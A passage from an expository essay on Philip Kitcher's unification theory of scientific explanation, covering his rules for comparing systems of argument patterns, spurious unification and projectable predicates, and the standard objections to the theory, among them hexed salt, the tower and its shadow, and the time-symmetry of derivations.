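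- Rule (C) compares unifying power. S must derive everything that S′ does, and one must be able to pair each pattern of S with a different pattern of S′ that is no more stringent. S is then more unifying if it also derives something extra, if some pattern of S′ is left without a partner, or if some pattern of S is more stringent than its partner.
- Rule (T) compares the stringency of patterns with the same classification, line by line. A line is tighter if it allows fewer substitutions for some letter, or has a fixed word where the other line has a letter, and is nowhere looser. One pattern is more stringent than another if at least one of its lines is tighter and none is looser.
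- Rule (R) compares patterns whose steps differ in detail. One pattern may require only that a line follow by principles of some general kind, while another spells out the intermediate steps. The detailed pattern is more stringent if it excludes some derivations that the other allows and admits no new ones.

Baron and Norton set out the simpler rules of the 1981 paper. Under one, the system with more conclusions is better when the patterns are equally good. Under another, the system with the smaller basis is better when the conclusions are the same, but this rule applies only if the smaller basis is part of the larger one. Rule (C) improves on this because it can compare systems that have no patterns in common. The 1981 paper also breaks ties between patterns that match in stringency and conclusions by favoring the one with fewer premises. This removes added premises that have no effect on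 what follows.

Rule (C) never ranks two systems above each other, and if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks X above Z. But it leaves many pairs unranked, including some from Kitcher's own examples. Suppose the independence premise of Refined Mendel is written as a probability of 0.5 for every pair of locations. Refined Mendel then has a fixed number where Morgan's pattern has a blank, so it is more stringent under (T). But Morgan's pattern covers more cases, so neither system is at least as good as the other in every respect. Geneticists switched to Morgan's pattern for a simpler reason. They learned that the independence premise is false, so it no longer belonged to K, and derivations that used it were no longer acceptable.

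Watson-Crick is looser than Morgan in line 4, where ½ has become a blank, but it spells out how the traits follow from the DNA. Kitcher notes that extensions of this kind easily make a pattern more stringent in the sense of (R). He calls a conflict between (T) and (R) a "worrying theoretical possibility" and hopes that some further pattern will then combine the advantages of both. But the step from Morgan to Watson-Crick in his own sequence already seems to involve such a conflict.

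### When the factors conflict

A toy case shows how much depends on the missing weights. Suppose system A derives 10 facts from 2 patterns, system B derives 12 facts from 3 patterns, and all five patterns are equally stringent. One natural score is the number of facts derived per pattern. Another is the number of facts derived minus a fixed penalty for each pattern.

| Score | System A | System B | Preferred |
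|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions per pattern | 5 | 4 | A |
| Conclusions minus 1 per pattern | 8 | 9 | B |
| Conclusions minus 2 per pattern | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| Conclusions minus 3 per pattern | 4 | 3 | A |
| Rule (C) | No score | No score | Unranked |

With a penalty of λ per pattern, A scores 10 − 2λ and B scores 12 − 3λ, so B scores higher whenever λ is less than 2. The penalty is the number of extra facts a new pattern must yield to be worth adding. System B has one more pattern than A and yields two more facts, so anyone who requires three extra facts from a new pattern will prefer A.

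Rule (C) cannot rank A above B, because A derives fewer facts and so cannot derive everything that B does. It cannot rank B above A either, because B's three patterns cannot each be paired with a different one of A's two. Even a system that derives one fact from one pattern is unranked against a system that derives ten thousand facts from two, although hardly anyone would hesitate between them.

Giving no answer for some pairs has some advantages. A formula gives an answer for every pair, but two people who choose different penalties will get different answers from the same corpus and patterns. They would have to agree on the penalty beforehand for the score to have even the weakest grade of independence, and the corpus doesn't determine what the penalty should be. Both formulas also need a finite number of conclusions. Newton's pattern gives the position of a falling stone at every moment,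 which is infinitely many statements, so someone must first decide what counts as one fact. Rule (C) avoids that decision because it depends only on whether one set of conclusions includes the other.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, observes that Kitcher deliberately left the relative weights of the three factors unspecified. Baron and Norton describe the choice as a "Goldilocks" trade-off. In their example, one system uses 20 fairly stringent patterns and another reaches the same conclusions with 15 looser ones, and they say we have to decide such cases individually. Kitcher accepted that for some possible bodies of belief there may be no fact about which system is best, and so no definite explanatory store. He argued that for the beliefs people have actually held, the incomplete rules are enough to settle the disputed cases. That may be a reasonable hope for a philosopher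 who wants to exclude a few bad explanations, but it is less help to someone who has to rank hundreds of machine-written theories or proofs, where many pairs will probably differ in the way A and B do.

Kitcher also suggested that the conflicts might not matter. His principle (O), which he labelled an expression of optimism, holds that for any two sets of patterns there is a third with no more patterns than either, which yields every conclusion that either yields. Each pattern in the third set has its own counterpart in each original set and is at least as stringent as that counterpart. In the toy case, this would be a system with at most two patterns that derives all of A's facts and all of B's. If A and B share 8 facts, it would derive at least 14. It would beat both under rule (C), so nobody would need to choose between them.

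Kitcher wrote that he did not know whether (O), or some useful restriction of it, is true. Without a restriction, it is false. Suppose that one system consists of a single pattern so stringent that only one derivation fits it, while another derives a hundred facts from five ordinary patterns. The combined system may not have more patterns than the first, so it could have only one. That pattern would have to be at least as stringent as the first system's, so at most one derivation would fit it, and it could not yield a hundred facts. One could restrict (O) to exclude such extreme patterns, but one would then have to say which patterns are too extreme and show that (O) holds for the rest.

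A restricted version would still guarantee only that a better system exists. Until someone found that system, the rules would give no reason to prefer A to B or B to A. The toy case also assumes that A has two patterns and B has three, although someone could try to rewrite B's three patterns as one.

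## Deciding what counts as one pattern

If someone rewrites B's three patterns as one, system B derives 12 facts per pattern while system A still derives 5. B then scores much higher, although it derives nothing new. Such a rewriting may be a real discovery, as when James Clerk Maxwell found a common way to derive facts about light, electricity and magnetism. It may also be spurious unification, so counting patterns is of little use without a rule for telling the two cases apart. The two tricks philosophers have mostly discussed are deriving facts from themselves and gerrymandering, which means combining unrelated patterns by using a contrived vocabulary.

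### Deriving facts from themselves

The pattern "P, therefore P", where P can be any accepted sentence, scores badly because it is hardly stringent. Gijsbers sets out a way to improve it, which Kitcher had noticed in 1981. The method is to list the conclusions of any good pattern and change the filling instructions so that P can only be a sentence from that list. The new pattern has the same conclusions as the good one and is at least as stringent, because the good pattern needs at least one way of filling its blanks for each conclusion and so permits at least as many substitutions.

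Replacing the premises of Mendel's pattern with its conclusion turns the argument from alleles and probabilities into "three quarters of the offspring should have round seeds, therefore three quarters of the offspring should have round seeds". Doing the same to every pattern in a system produces a rival system in which each fact is its own explanation, with the same number of patterns and the same conclusions as the original.

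In 1981 Kitcher added a requirement to rule out spurious unification. Suppose we loosen the instructions for filling a pattern's blanks so that any expression of the right grammatical type can go into each one. If the loosened pattern could yield any sentence at all, the original pattern's unification was spurious. His reason was that the fixed words in such a pattern are "idling", so the filling instructions alone determine which sentences it yields. "P, therefore P" fails this test even if its instructions allow only a restricted list of sentences to replace P. So does "God wants P, and whatever God wants is the case, therefore P".

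In an argument first published in 2007, Gijsbers replied that the requirement is both too strong and too weak. It excludes exactly those patterns whose last line is a bare letter, such as "P; if P then Q; therefore Q", but inferences of this form can explain things. In his example, someone asks why a rose is red and learns that John planted it and that John plants only red roses. Kitcher could answer that a pattern about gardeners would also cover this case. Its last line could be "α is a rose of colour β", which passes the test because it contains fixed words.

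A more general version of the objection is harder to answer. Gijsbers assumes that if we can explain some facts, we can also explain whatever follows from them by logic, such as their conjunction. Kitcher then needs patterns for logical inference, and there are three ways to provide them:

- He could add a separate pattern for every valid form of inference, but there are infinitely many, so no system would be unified.
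- He could add one pattern, "P, therefore anything that follows from P", but it ends in a bare letter and violates the requirement.
- He could leave logical inferences out of the count, but then the best system would use nothing else, and "P, therefore P" is itself a logical inference.

One can question the assumption. Even if Newton's laws explain Galileo's law, they may not explain "Galileo's law holds or cats are fish", which follows from it. Kitcher's patterns can also include logical steps without a separate pattern for each kind of step. But Kitcher would then have to say which consequences of an explained fact need their own explanation.

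The requirement is too weak because a few fixed words in the conclusion are enough to satisfy it. Gijsbers gives the pattern "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", where α may be any object that a good pattern has shown to be bigger than the moon. This pattern passes because it yields only sentences about things being bigger than the moon, however far we loosen the filling instructions. The self-derivation about round seeds passes for the same reason. Votsis (2015) reports in *Unification* that Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert had found a similar gap in 1994. If a theory about what God wants itself restricts God's wishes to the weather, loosening the filling instructions does not remove the restriction.

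Letting the fixed words vary as well does not help. A valid argument stays valid when we replace its non-logical words consistently, so a good pattern could then yield every sentence of the same form as its conclusion, just as the self-derivation could.

Baron and Norton defend Kitcher by repeating his point about idle words, which does not deal with the moon pattern. They also suggest that in genuine unification the conclusions share a feature that makes them follow from similar premises in a similar way. The moon pattern's conclusions do share a feature, and so do its premises, which are the same sentences as the conclusions. The problem is that the derivation would work just as well without that feature. Baron and Norton may have this in mind, but they concede that the difference between genuine and spurious unification is hard to state exactly, and a program would need an exact statement.

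A more promising solution is to count premises. Schurz and Lambert count the facts that remain underived, much as Friedman did. A self-derivation takes as a premise everything it concludes, so it leaves this number unchanged. This works better than banning derivations whose conclusion is one of their premises, since such a ban is too easy to evade, for instance with "P and Q, therefore P". Gijsbers agrees that Schurz and Lambert's theory avoids the problem. However, their theory no longer treats the number of patterns as the main thing to minimise.

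### Fusing two patterns into one

The early chemists' pattern and Mendel's pattern both end with a ratio, such as 1 to 8 for the weights in water or 3 to 1 for round and wrinkled peas. Let us call something a "blend" if it is either a chemical compound or a cross between two plants. The "recipe" of a compound is its formula with the atomic weights, and the recipe of a cross is the genotypes of the parents. We can now write a single pattern:

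1. α is a blend with recipe β.
2. Blends with recipe β have the ratio γ.
3. The ratio in α is γ.

Water and the peas both fit this pattern, yet nobody has discovered anything that chemistry and heredity have in common.

Kitcher saw that such fusions threatened his whole method of excluding bad explanations, and he asked whether they made his principles "toothless". He excludes a bad derivation by showing that anyone who accepts it needs an extra pattern for it. Suppose someone replaces one good derivation in the explanatory store with a bad one. Because a generating set must be complete, they have to write an exception into the good pattern and add a second pattern for the bad derivation. But they could then fuse the two patterns and have no more than before.

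Rule (C) does not rank the fused pattern above the good one, because the fused pattern allows a derivation that the good one excludes and so is not more stringent. But the rule does not clearly rank it lower either, so it gives no clear grounds for rejecting the bad derivation. A formula that ignores stringency, such as conclusions per pattern, would rank many fused patterns above the separate patterns they combine.

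Banning the word "or" from patterns would not stop this, since "blend" is a single word. Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why the form of a predicate is a poor guide. His predicate "grue" applies to green things examined before some future date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If observed instances always supported a generalisation, these emeralds would support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald not examined before that date is blue.

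"Grue" looks like a disguised disjunction, but that impression depends on which words we start with. "Bleen" applies to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise". Goodman held that "green" is projectable, meaning that its observed instances support generalisations to new cases, and that "grue" is not. He attributed the difference to people's long record of using "green", but not "grue", in generalisations.

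Kitcher allows patterns to use only predicates that are projectable in the language of the corpus. This rule applies to the schematic sentences, the filling instructions and the classification. If a pattern breaks the rule, we must split it into elementary patterns that obey the rule and count those. Weighing a thousand compounds gives us no reason to expect anything about peas, so "blend" is not projectable and the fused pattern counts as two.

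This deals with the second trick but not the first. The self-derivation about round seeds uses the same predicates as Mendel's own pattern, so it is just as acceptable under the rule. Gijsbers observes that the 1989 essay does not discuss self-derivation and that its theory is just as vulnerable to it.

### What the rule costs

The number of patterns now depends on a community's language. Two communities that accepted the same facts and wrote down the same derivations would still count different numbers of patterns if "blend" were projectable in only one of their languages. Kitcher acknowledges that his ban on artificial fusions assumes a shared language. The measure therefore has only the weakest grade of independence. A program that counted patterns would need a list of projectable predicates as part of its input.

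A community could also try to raise its score by changing its language. Kitcher does not want to forbid this, because some of the best unifications in science introduced new vocabulary. After Maxwell, physicists could describe both light and electromagnetic radiation as transverse waves travelling at the same velocity. Kitcher allows a change of language or belief for the sake of unification only if what people already accept gives no strong arguments against it. Before Maxwell, physicists treated light as a separate subject only because they saw nothing it shared with electricity or magnetism, so there was no argument to overcome.

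One argument against "blend" and similar inventions starts from the generalisation "everything that is copper or a raven conducts electricity or is black". If "copper or a raven" were projectable, testing pieces of copper would support the whole generalisation and so give us grounds for a belief about ravens. People have never reasoned this way. Declaring the predicate projectable does not answer the argument, because its defenders would also have to revise what counts as evidence for what. Kitcher expects this revision to change so many other beliefs that some of the changes would conflict with well-supported beliefs.

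Kitcher illustrates the condition with two episodes. Charles Darwin showed how much evolution by natural selection would unify, and he also answered the standing objections, such as the gaps in the fossil record and the apparent uselessness of complex organs in their early stages. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift would have unified many facts about rocks, fossils and ancient climates, but geologists in the 1920s and 1930s had what looked like a compelling argument that continents cannot move. Wegener could not rebut it, so they rejected the theory, and Kitcher's condition explains why that was reasonable.

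Wegener was right that continents move, so a program that scored theories by the standards of 1930 would have given a real unification no credit. The same dependence on a community's standards could deny credit to a machine that introduces an unfamiliar but useful concept.

### Correct explanations and the ideal long run

So far, the procedure settles which explanations are acceptable to a community, but an acceptable explanation may be wrong. Kitcher rejects defining a correct explanation as a derivation in E(K) when K contains all truths, for two reasons. The truths have to be stated in some language, and which predicates are projectable may vary between languages. The set of all truths would also include truths about what explains what, so we wouldn't need a theory of unification to find them.

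His alternative follows Immanuel Kant and Charles Peirce's idea that truth depends on inquiry. He supposes that science continues forever and that scientists change their language, beliefs and explanations only in rational ways, which include seeking more unification under the conditions above. A predicate is correctly projectable if scientists treat it as projectable in the limit of this process. A statement is true if it belongs to the corpus in the limit, and a derivation is a correct explanation if it belongs to the explanatory store in the limit.

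The account may look circular, because projectable predicates help to determine which changes are rational, and rational changes determine which predicates are projectable. Kitcher replies that at each stage scientists rely only on the predicates they accept as projectable at that time, so the definition of a rational change does not use the notion of correct projectability.

Kitcher also uses this account to answer David Lewis's question, "What if the world isn't unified?" Suppose that many unrelated causes produce the phenomena. A scientist whom Kitcher calls the obsessive unifier might still find a system that derives descriptions of them all from a few patterns but leaves out some of the real causes. If explanation is unification, this system explains the phenomena, so either explanation has nothing to do with finding causes or philosophers have decided in advance that nature must be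 unified.

Kitcher denied that the best unified system could leave out any causes. On his view, "because" gets its meaning from explanation and explanation from unification, so nothing can be a cause if it never appears in the explanations that science reaches in the limit. He could have said instead that the world happens to be unified, but he doubted that one thing can explain another in any sense apart from its place in a unified system.

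He allows that the world may not be simple. Science might end with a few patterns in one world and need a great many in another, however hard people tried to reduce them. The answer is consistent, but it rules out any mistake that ideal science would never correct. Lewis's question remains open for anyone who thinks that even ideal science could miss a cause.

The ideal-limit account does not depend on any present community's language, so it could achieve more than the weakest grade of independence. But it would achieve the stronger grade, independence of a community's language and beliefs, only if communities that started with different languages all reached the same limit, and the definition does not guarantee that they would. The strongest grade is even harder to achieve, because the limit depends on how inquirers search for order. No one can compute a score from the final state of science,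 so a program has to use the predicates that people accept now, and its score has only the weakest grade of independence.

### Roland's rival system

Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, argues that Kitcher's inquirers could not recognise an obsessive unifier. Kitcher had said that such unifiers are nothing to fear, because scientists will see that no single pattern has true instances covering every case and will use many. Roland's example is a pattern that explains why two groups of organisms share a trait, such as milk production in bats and whales. It has four premises: the groups have a common ancestor, the ancestor had the trait, the trait is heritable, and nothing has changed it since.

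We can put "God willed that" in front of each premise and add a fifth premise, "whatever God wills obtains", and the conclusion still follows. We can do this to every pattern in science. The resulting system has the same number of patterns and the same conclusions as the original, and it is equally stringent, because each derivation in one system corresponds to a derivation in the other. It may even score higher, because Kitcher held in 1981 that patterns unify better when they share a common core, and the new patterns all share the same outer form. Roland sees no good reason to reward a shared core but not a shared outer form.

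Roland argues that Kitcher cannot reply that God contributes nothing to these derivations without arguing in a circle. For Kitcher, the parts of a theory that contribute are those that appear in its successful patterns, and God appears in all the new ones. Kitcher could call God superfluous only by consulting the original patterns, which assumes that they are the better system. Appealing to parsimony has the same problem, since parsimony was supposed to be defined by the number of patterns, and that number is the same in both systems.

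Kitcher has a better reply in the 1981 tie-breaking rule, which favours the pattern with fewer premises. The original pattern has four and Roland's has five. But a small change of wording gets around this rule. "God brought it about that the trait is heritable" already implies that the trait is heritable, so using this phrase throughout makes the fifth premise unnecessary. Counting words or symbols instead of premises would still penalise the longer version, but the score would then depend on how one writes the theory down.

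Kitcher can also reply that his procedure accepts a derivation only if all its premises belong to the corpus K, and the corpus of modern science contains no statements about what God willed. Roland relaxes this condition because Kitcher admits that scientists sometimes add new premises to K when explaining something. The objection therefore has little force against a score for a fixed corpus. It has more force against the ideal-limit account, where the search for unification helps determine what the corpus will contain.

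Roland's remedy is causal realism, the view that the world has a causal order that does not depend on anyone's attempts to systematise it. A realist can say that God is idle because God's will is not among the causes of milk production, whatever the patterns look like. Kitcher had avoided this view because he did not see how people could learn about such an order except through their explanations. Roland thinks they can learn about it by generalising successfully from samples of natural kinds, such as gold or electrons. If he is right, facts about causes are independent of human cognition, but those facts, rather than the unification score, decide which derivations explain.

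### Natural properties instead of accepted predicates

Realism about properties is a smaller step. Lewis needed it for his theory of laws, which resembles the unification view. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he defines the laws of nature as the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity with information about the world. He noticed that a perverse choice of vocabulary can make any system simple. Let F be a predicate that applies to everything in possible worlds where the system holds and to nothing in other worlds. The system then reduces to one axiom, "everything is F".

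Lewis's remedy was to require that the basic vocabulary refer only to perfectly natural properties, which make the things that share them objectively similar. Physicists try to discover these properties, and the usual examples are mass and charge. "Grue" corresponds to a less natural property than "blue" does, whatever words people use. He admitted that no one had yet solved the problem of what makes a formulation simple, but he thought it could not be solved without some limit on vocabulary.

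Restricting predicates may not be enough, however. Kovacs, in *Metaphysically Explanatory Unification*, adapts Kitcher's theory to explanations in metaphysics and considers a pattern called One for All. Its only premise is the conjunction of all the truths to be systematised, and its conclusion can be any of them. The pattern looks stringent, because only one sentence can serve as the premise, and it derives everything. Restricting the predicates in the premises does not exclude it, because the predicates in the conclusion of a valid argument must normally appear in the premises too, so every system that covers all the truths contains the same predicates. Kovacs therefore asks to what degree the facts described by the premises are natural. A conjunction of all truths describes an extremely unnatural fact. But Kovacs takes naturalness as a basic notion and does not say how much it weighs against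 the number and stringency of patterns, so a program could not apply the test as it stands.

If natural properties exist, they are the same for every community and every kind of mind. A rule based on them would give the choice of vocabulary the strongest grade of independence, although the overall score would still depend on the corpus and the weights. But it is hard to know which properties are natural. Lewis held that physicists discover natural properties and laws together, and that one excellent reason to believe in a new natural property is that every satisfactory system of laws needs it. In practice, a program would take its list from current science, as it would under Kitcher's rule, and get the same score. The two views disagree about whether the list could be wrong in a way that ideal science would never reveal.

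*Unification as a Measure of Natural Classification* (Gijsbers 2014) proposes using an amended version of Schurz and Lambert's measure of unification to determine how natural a classification is. Someone who does this cannot also use naturalness to decide whether the unification is genuine, unless they have separate evidence that the classification is natural.

Votsis tries to detect artificial fusions without a list of approved predicates, by asking whether support for one part of a hypothesis affects support for another. One example, adapted from Goodman, joins three true claims: that 8497 is not prime, that the moon's far side is not flat, and that Elizabeth I was crowned on a Sunday. Evidence for any one of these claims presumably has no bearing on the others. Roughly, two parts are connected if some consequence of one changes the probability of some consequence of the other, or if together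 they imply a basic fact that neither implies alone. Votsis considers every way of dividing a hypothesis into parts and calculates the proportion of pairs that are disconnected. The lower this proportion, the more unified the hypothesis. The blend pattern would score as poorly unified, because the composition of water does not affect what we should expect from peas.

The probabilities in this test are objective frequencies or tendencies in the world, so the result should not depend on anyone's language or beliefs, which in principle is the strongest grade of independence. But Votsis admits that the measure is hard to use, since people can only estimate such probabilities from the evidence they have. It is even harder to apply to mathematics, because the test covers only statements whose probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a theorem has a probability of 1.

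## Testing the measure on irrelevant and backwards derivations

Once a program has its list of acceptable predicates, we can test whether Kitcher's procedure rejects the derivations that almost everyone rejects as explanations. Kitcher has to show that any system containing such a derivation unifies the corpus less well than a system without it. In practice, he changes only the part of the explanatory store that deals with similar conclusions. He says that if a more radical reorganisation could include the bad derivation and score just as well, his account implies that people were wrong to reject it.

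### Hexed salt and idle clauses

A magician "hexes" some table salt by waving his hands over it. Someone then drops the salt into water, and it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can derive that this salt dissolved from the fact that the magician hexed it. Henry Kyburg invented the example in 1965, and Salmon took it up in 1970.

Kitcher's reply starts with the chemists' pattern, which derives the dissolving of salt from the molecular structure of salt and water and the breaking and forming of bonds, whether or not the salt is hexed. Suppose the corpus records that ten samples dissolved and that the magician had hexed three of them. The chemists' pattern yields all ten facts, while the hexing pattern alone yields three. A system with both patterns also yields ten, but it uses one more pattern than it needs. Applying the chemists' pattern only to the seven unhexed samples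 would avoid the duplication, but it would violate the requirement that a generating set be complete. The ban on gerrymandered predicates also rules out a single pattern for everything that is "hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride".

This argument depends on the unhexed samples. In a harder version, hexing requires only that the magician mutter an incantation while thinking of the object, so that all salt is hexable even if most of it is never hexed. The derivation now runs:

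1. This is a hexable sample of table salt.
2. Someone placed it in water.
3. Whenever someone places a hexable sample of table salt in water, it dissolves.
4. The sample dissolved.

This derivation covers every sample, so the chemists' pattern no longer yields more facts about salt. Kitcher considers two ways a rival system could connect the derivation with the rest of chemistry. The rival could first derive by ordinary chemistry that all table salt dissolves, and then infer that all hexable table salt does. Or it could restrict every pattern in chemistry to hexable substances. Kitcher compares this restriction to adding to every explanation the clause that its objects are identical to themselves. In both cases, he appeals to a principle of simplification, under which we should remove redundant premises, unnecessary steps and idle clauses.

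In the rewritten chemistry, as in Roland's system about God's will, counting patterns does not detect the idle clauses, so a scoring program would need a separate test for them. It could test "hexable" by deleting the word from lines 1 and 3 together, then checking that the conclusion still follows and that the new line 3 still belongs to the corpus. Deleting it from line 1 alone would make the word appear necessary, because line 3 would no longer apply to the sample. The program can run this test when the idle clause is a separate word, but it is harder when someone has coined a single word for hexable salt.

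### The tower and its shadow

When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a tower of height h casts a shadow of length h/tan θ on level ground. If we know the angle, we can derive the shadow's length from the tower's height, or the tower's height from the shadow's length. Only the first derivation seems to explain its conclusion. Sylvain Bromberger used cases like this in the 1960s to criticise Hempel's model of explanation.

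Kitcher accepts that the tower causes the shadow and that effects do not explain their causes, but he cannot reject the shadow derivation on those grounds, because he wants to derive causal claims from unification. On his view, scientists settle on the patterns that unify their beliefs, and other people absorb the resulting picture of what depends on what when they learn to talk about causes. So he has to show, without mentioning causes, that the shadow derivation scores badly.

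He does so by looking at how people explain the sizes of things in general. In an origin-and-development derivation, an object's present size follows from the conditions in which it originated and the changes it has undergone since. For the tower, the premises are that a designer planned a height of 30 metres, the builders carried out the plan and nothing has altered the tower since. The same pattern applies to organisms, stars and mountain ranges, although they change much more after they originate.

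The pattern also covers an apparent exception. Van Fraassen imagined a tower whose builder wanted it to cast a shadow of a particular length, so that the shadow seems to explain the height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports that several critics, including Kitcher and Salmon, reply that the desire for such a shadow explains the height, rather than the shadow itself. That desire is one of the conditions in which the tower originated.

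The shadow pattern, a rival to the origin-and-development pattern, derives an object's size from the length of its shadow. If we use both, we have an extra pattern and no new conclusions. If we use only the shadow pattern, we lose conclusions about objects in the dark, because they cast no shadows. Kitcher treats crossing shadows in the same way. Deriving a shadow's shape from the object that casts it works even when there is only one shadow, while explaining a change in its shape by the presence of another shadow works only when two cross.

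An object in the dark still has a disposition to cast a shadow, in that it would cast one of a certain length if someone shone a light on it from a certain angle. A dispositional-shadow pattern derives sizes from such dispositions, and Kitcher tries to extend it to everything that the origin-and-development pattern covers:

- A transparent pane of glass would cast a shadow if someone coated it with opaque material.
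- An object that gives off light would cast a shadow if someone blocked its own light.
- A galaxy would cast a shadow on some hypothetical, enormous surface.
- The lining of an embryo's gut would cast a shadow if someone unrolled and illuminated it.
- A DNA molecule would produce an absorption pattern on a special surface if someone coated and irradiated it.

Kitcher grants, for the sake of argument, that every object has a suitable disposition. But the predicate that covers them all is a long disjunction of unrelated dispositions, so it is not projectable. We therefore have to split the pattern into many, and the origin-and-development pattern again unifies better.

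Gijsbers is uneasy about admitting dispositions at all, because saying that an object has a disposition means saying what would happen to it under certain conditions, which is close to a causal claim. Kitcher could leave dispositions out, and the shadow pattern would then do even worse. But some scientific knowledge may be dispositional. Saying that an electron has a certain mass arguably implies that it would accelerate at a certain rate under a given force. If the corpus already contains causal claims in this form, Kitcher has not derived causation from unification alone.

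Kitcher's solution also depends on the fact that some things cast no shadow. Mulnix (2011), in *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*, briefly raises the possibility of a world where everything casts a shadow. The simple shadow pattern would then cover every object without any contrived predicate, and it would no longer be at a disadvantage in the number of conclusions it yields. Yet it seems that towers in that world would still explain their shadows, and not the reverse.

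### When records are missing

The shadow pattern can also yield new conclusions in the actual world. Gijsbers points out that the corpus may contain the length of a flagpole's shadow and the position of the sun but nothing about the pole's history. We can then derive the pole's height with the shadow pattern but not with the origin-and-development pattern.

Rule (C) still leaves the two systems unranked, because the one with the shadow pattern has both more conclusions and more patterns, whereas Kitcher needed that system to rank lower. A formula that counts conclusions and subtracts a fixed penalty for each pattern would even favour the system with the shadow pattern if enough objects lacked a recorded history. For example, if an aerial photograph shows the shadows of 1,000 buildings whose construction nobody recorded, adding the shadow pattern raises the score for any penalty below 1,000.

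Gijsbers thinks Kitcher can escape only by assuming that all the relevant information is available, which would be a large concession because Kitcher wanted to avoid such idealisations. But Kitcher lets scientists add new premises to the corpus when they explain something, so he could say that the pole's unknown history explains its height. This reply is sensible, but it relies on premises outside the corpus, which a program that scores the corpus would not have.

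Todd Jones gave a different answer in 1995, which Mulnix endorses. He argued that a partial derivation of the preferred kind can be more unifying than an exact derivation of the wrong kind. For example, we might derive the flagpole's height from the fact that somebody put it up at a height that suited some purpose and that it has hardly changed since. From this we can work out roughly what height to expect and what further information to look for, without needing a new pattern. But we can't derive the exact height, and Kitcher's rules compare sets of whole conclusions. To use Jones's answer, a program would need a way to give credit for part of a conclusion.

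Gaps in the corpus can also give an accidental generalisation the same role as a law. In another of Gijsbers's examples, a tornado has destroyed a town, and all that survives is a list of its inhabitants, with their clubs and whether they were bald. Every member of the local Rotary club was bald, so we can use the pattern "X was a member of the Rotary; all members of the Rotary were bald; therefore X was bald". If the club had 200 members, this one pattern yields 200 facts that nobody can derive in any other way. Gijsbers argues that with enough members the extra conclusions must outweigh the extra pattern. Kitcher would then have to accept that each member was bald because he belonged to the Rotary.

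Hempel could have replied that the generalisation about the club is not a law of nature. Kitcher cannot reject the derivation on that ground, because he defines laws as the universal premises of explanatory derivations and so must first decide whether the derivation is explanatory. He might say instead that "member of the Rotary" is not projectable, since finding ten bald members gives us little reason to expect the eleventh to be bald. But he notes that some accidental generalisations contain only projectable predicates, such as "No emerald has a mass greater than 1,000 kilograms".

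Banning accidental generalisations would exclude some good explanations. Gijsbers asks why no member of the Rotary belonged to the Luxuriant Flowing Hair Club, which did not admit bald people. None did because all the Rotary's members were bald. So the same generalisation explains one fact but not another, and we can't tell which it explains from the number of facts it covers. A program that scored theories on a limited set of data would often have this problem, because an accidental correlation can cover as many entries as a law does.

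### Running derivations backwards

If we assume the corpus is complete, the flagpole has a known history and the shadow pattern is redundant again. But a complete corpus allows another objection. Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argued that Kitcher's theory cannot account for the direction of explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his main example, we treat the solar system as a closed system that obeys Newton's laws. We can derive the planets' positions at some later time from their present positions, velocities and masses and the forces on them, and we can derive their present positions from the same kind of information about the later time. People ordinarily regard only the first derivation as explanatory.

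A ball in the air shows how exact the symmetry is. Suppose it leaves the ground at 20 metres per second and gravity reduces its upward speed by 10 metres per second every second. After one second, it is rising at 10 metres per second. Its average speed was 15, so it is 15 metres up. We can also start from this later state and work backwards. If the ball is 15 metres up and rising at 10 metres per second, then one second earlier it must have been rising at 20. Its average speed over that second was again 15, so it started on the ground. Both derivations use the same law and the same kind of premises.

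A pattern for such problems would probably read "derive the state at one time from the state at another", which permits both directions. Completeness would then require anyone who used the pattern to accept the backward derivations too. One could make the pattern more stringent by adding a filling instruction that the derived state must be the later one. But a rival could add that it must be the earlier one, and nothing in rules (C) or (T) favours either instruction.

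Gijsbers generalises the objection to all the cases that the origin-and-development pattern covers. His end-and-regression pattern starts from an object's final state and the changes that led to it, and derives its earlier states. It cannot derive the final state, just as the origin-and-development pattern cannot derive the initial one. The known fundamental laws are symmetric in time, so the two patterns are equally unifying if all the information is available. Kitcher needed to assume that it is available to deal with the missing history of the flagpole. Without that assumption, he may need the shadow pattern to unify the corpus, and with it, he cannot use unification to justify preferring forward derivations.

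One response is to accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that forward and backward derivations may be equally explanatory in fundamental physics, in which case a measure that treats them alike is correct. This is not enough for Kitcher, because he claims that our ordinary judgements about causes, including their direction, come from unification.

Mulnix defends Kitcher with two further arguments from Jones. The first is that patterns belong to families, and a pattern unifies more if its family yields more conclusions. Forward derivations about planets belong to the same family as origin-and-development derivations about towers and animals. Backward patterns may also form a family, but Jones holds that it would yield less, since it cannot give us conclusions about the present and the future. Forward patterns have this advantage because people have records of the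 past and none of the future, so they can rarely supply the premises of a backward derivation about the present. An inquirer with complete information would not have this reason to prefer forward patterns. A program would also need a rule for deciding which patterns belong to the same family, and Kitcher's 1989 rules do not include one.

Jones's second argument applies even if we know the future. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, tends to increase, and this erases traces of the past. When an ice cube melts in a glass of warm water, we can derive the final temperature from the sizes and temperatures at the start. But we cannot work back from the final temperature to the ice cube, because the glass may have held cool water all along. Forward patterns therefore yield more conclusions about things described in large-scale terms such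 as temperature.

This asymmetry is real and does not depend on anyone's idea of a cause. But it doesn't settle Barnes's own example, because the planets' later positions and velocities still determine their earlier ones. The asymmetry is also reversed in some large-scale cases. A geologist can infer from a fossil that a certain animal once lived, but nobody could have derived the fossil from the animal's life, since most animals leave none. Mulnix reports that Barnes used arguments from evidence as a separate kind of counterexample. For these, Jones again relies on partial forward derivations, and therefore on partial credit.

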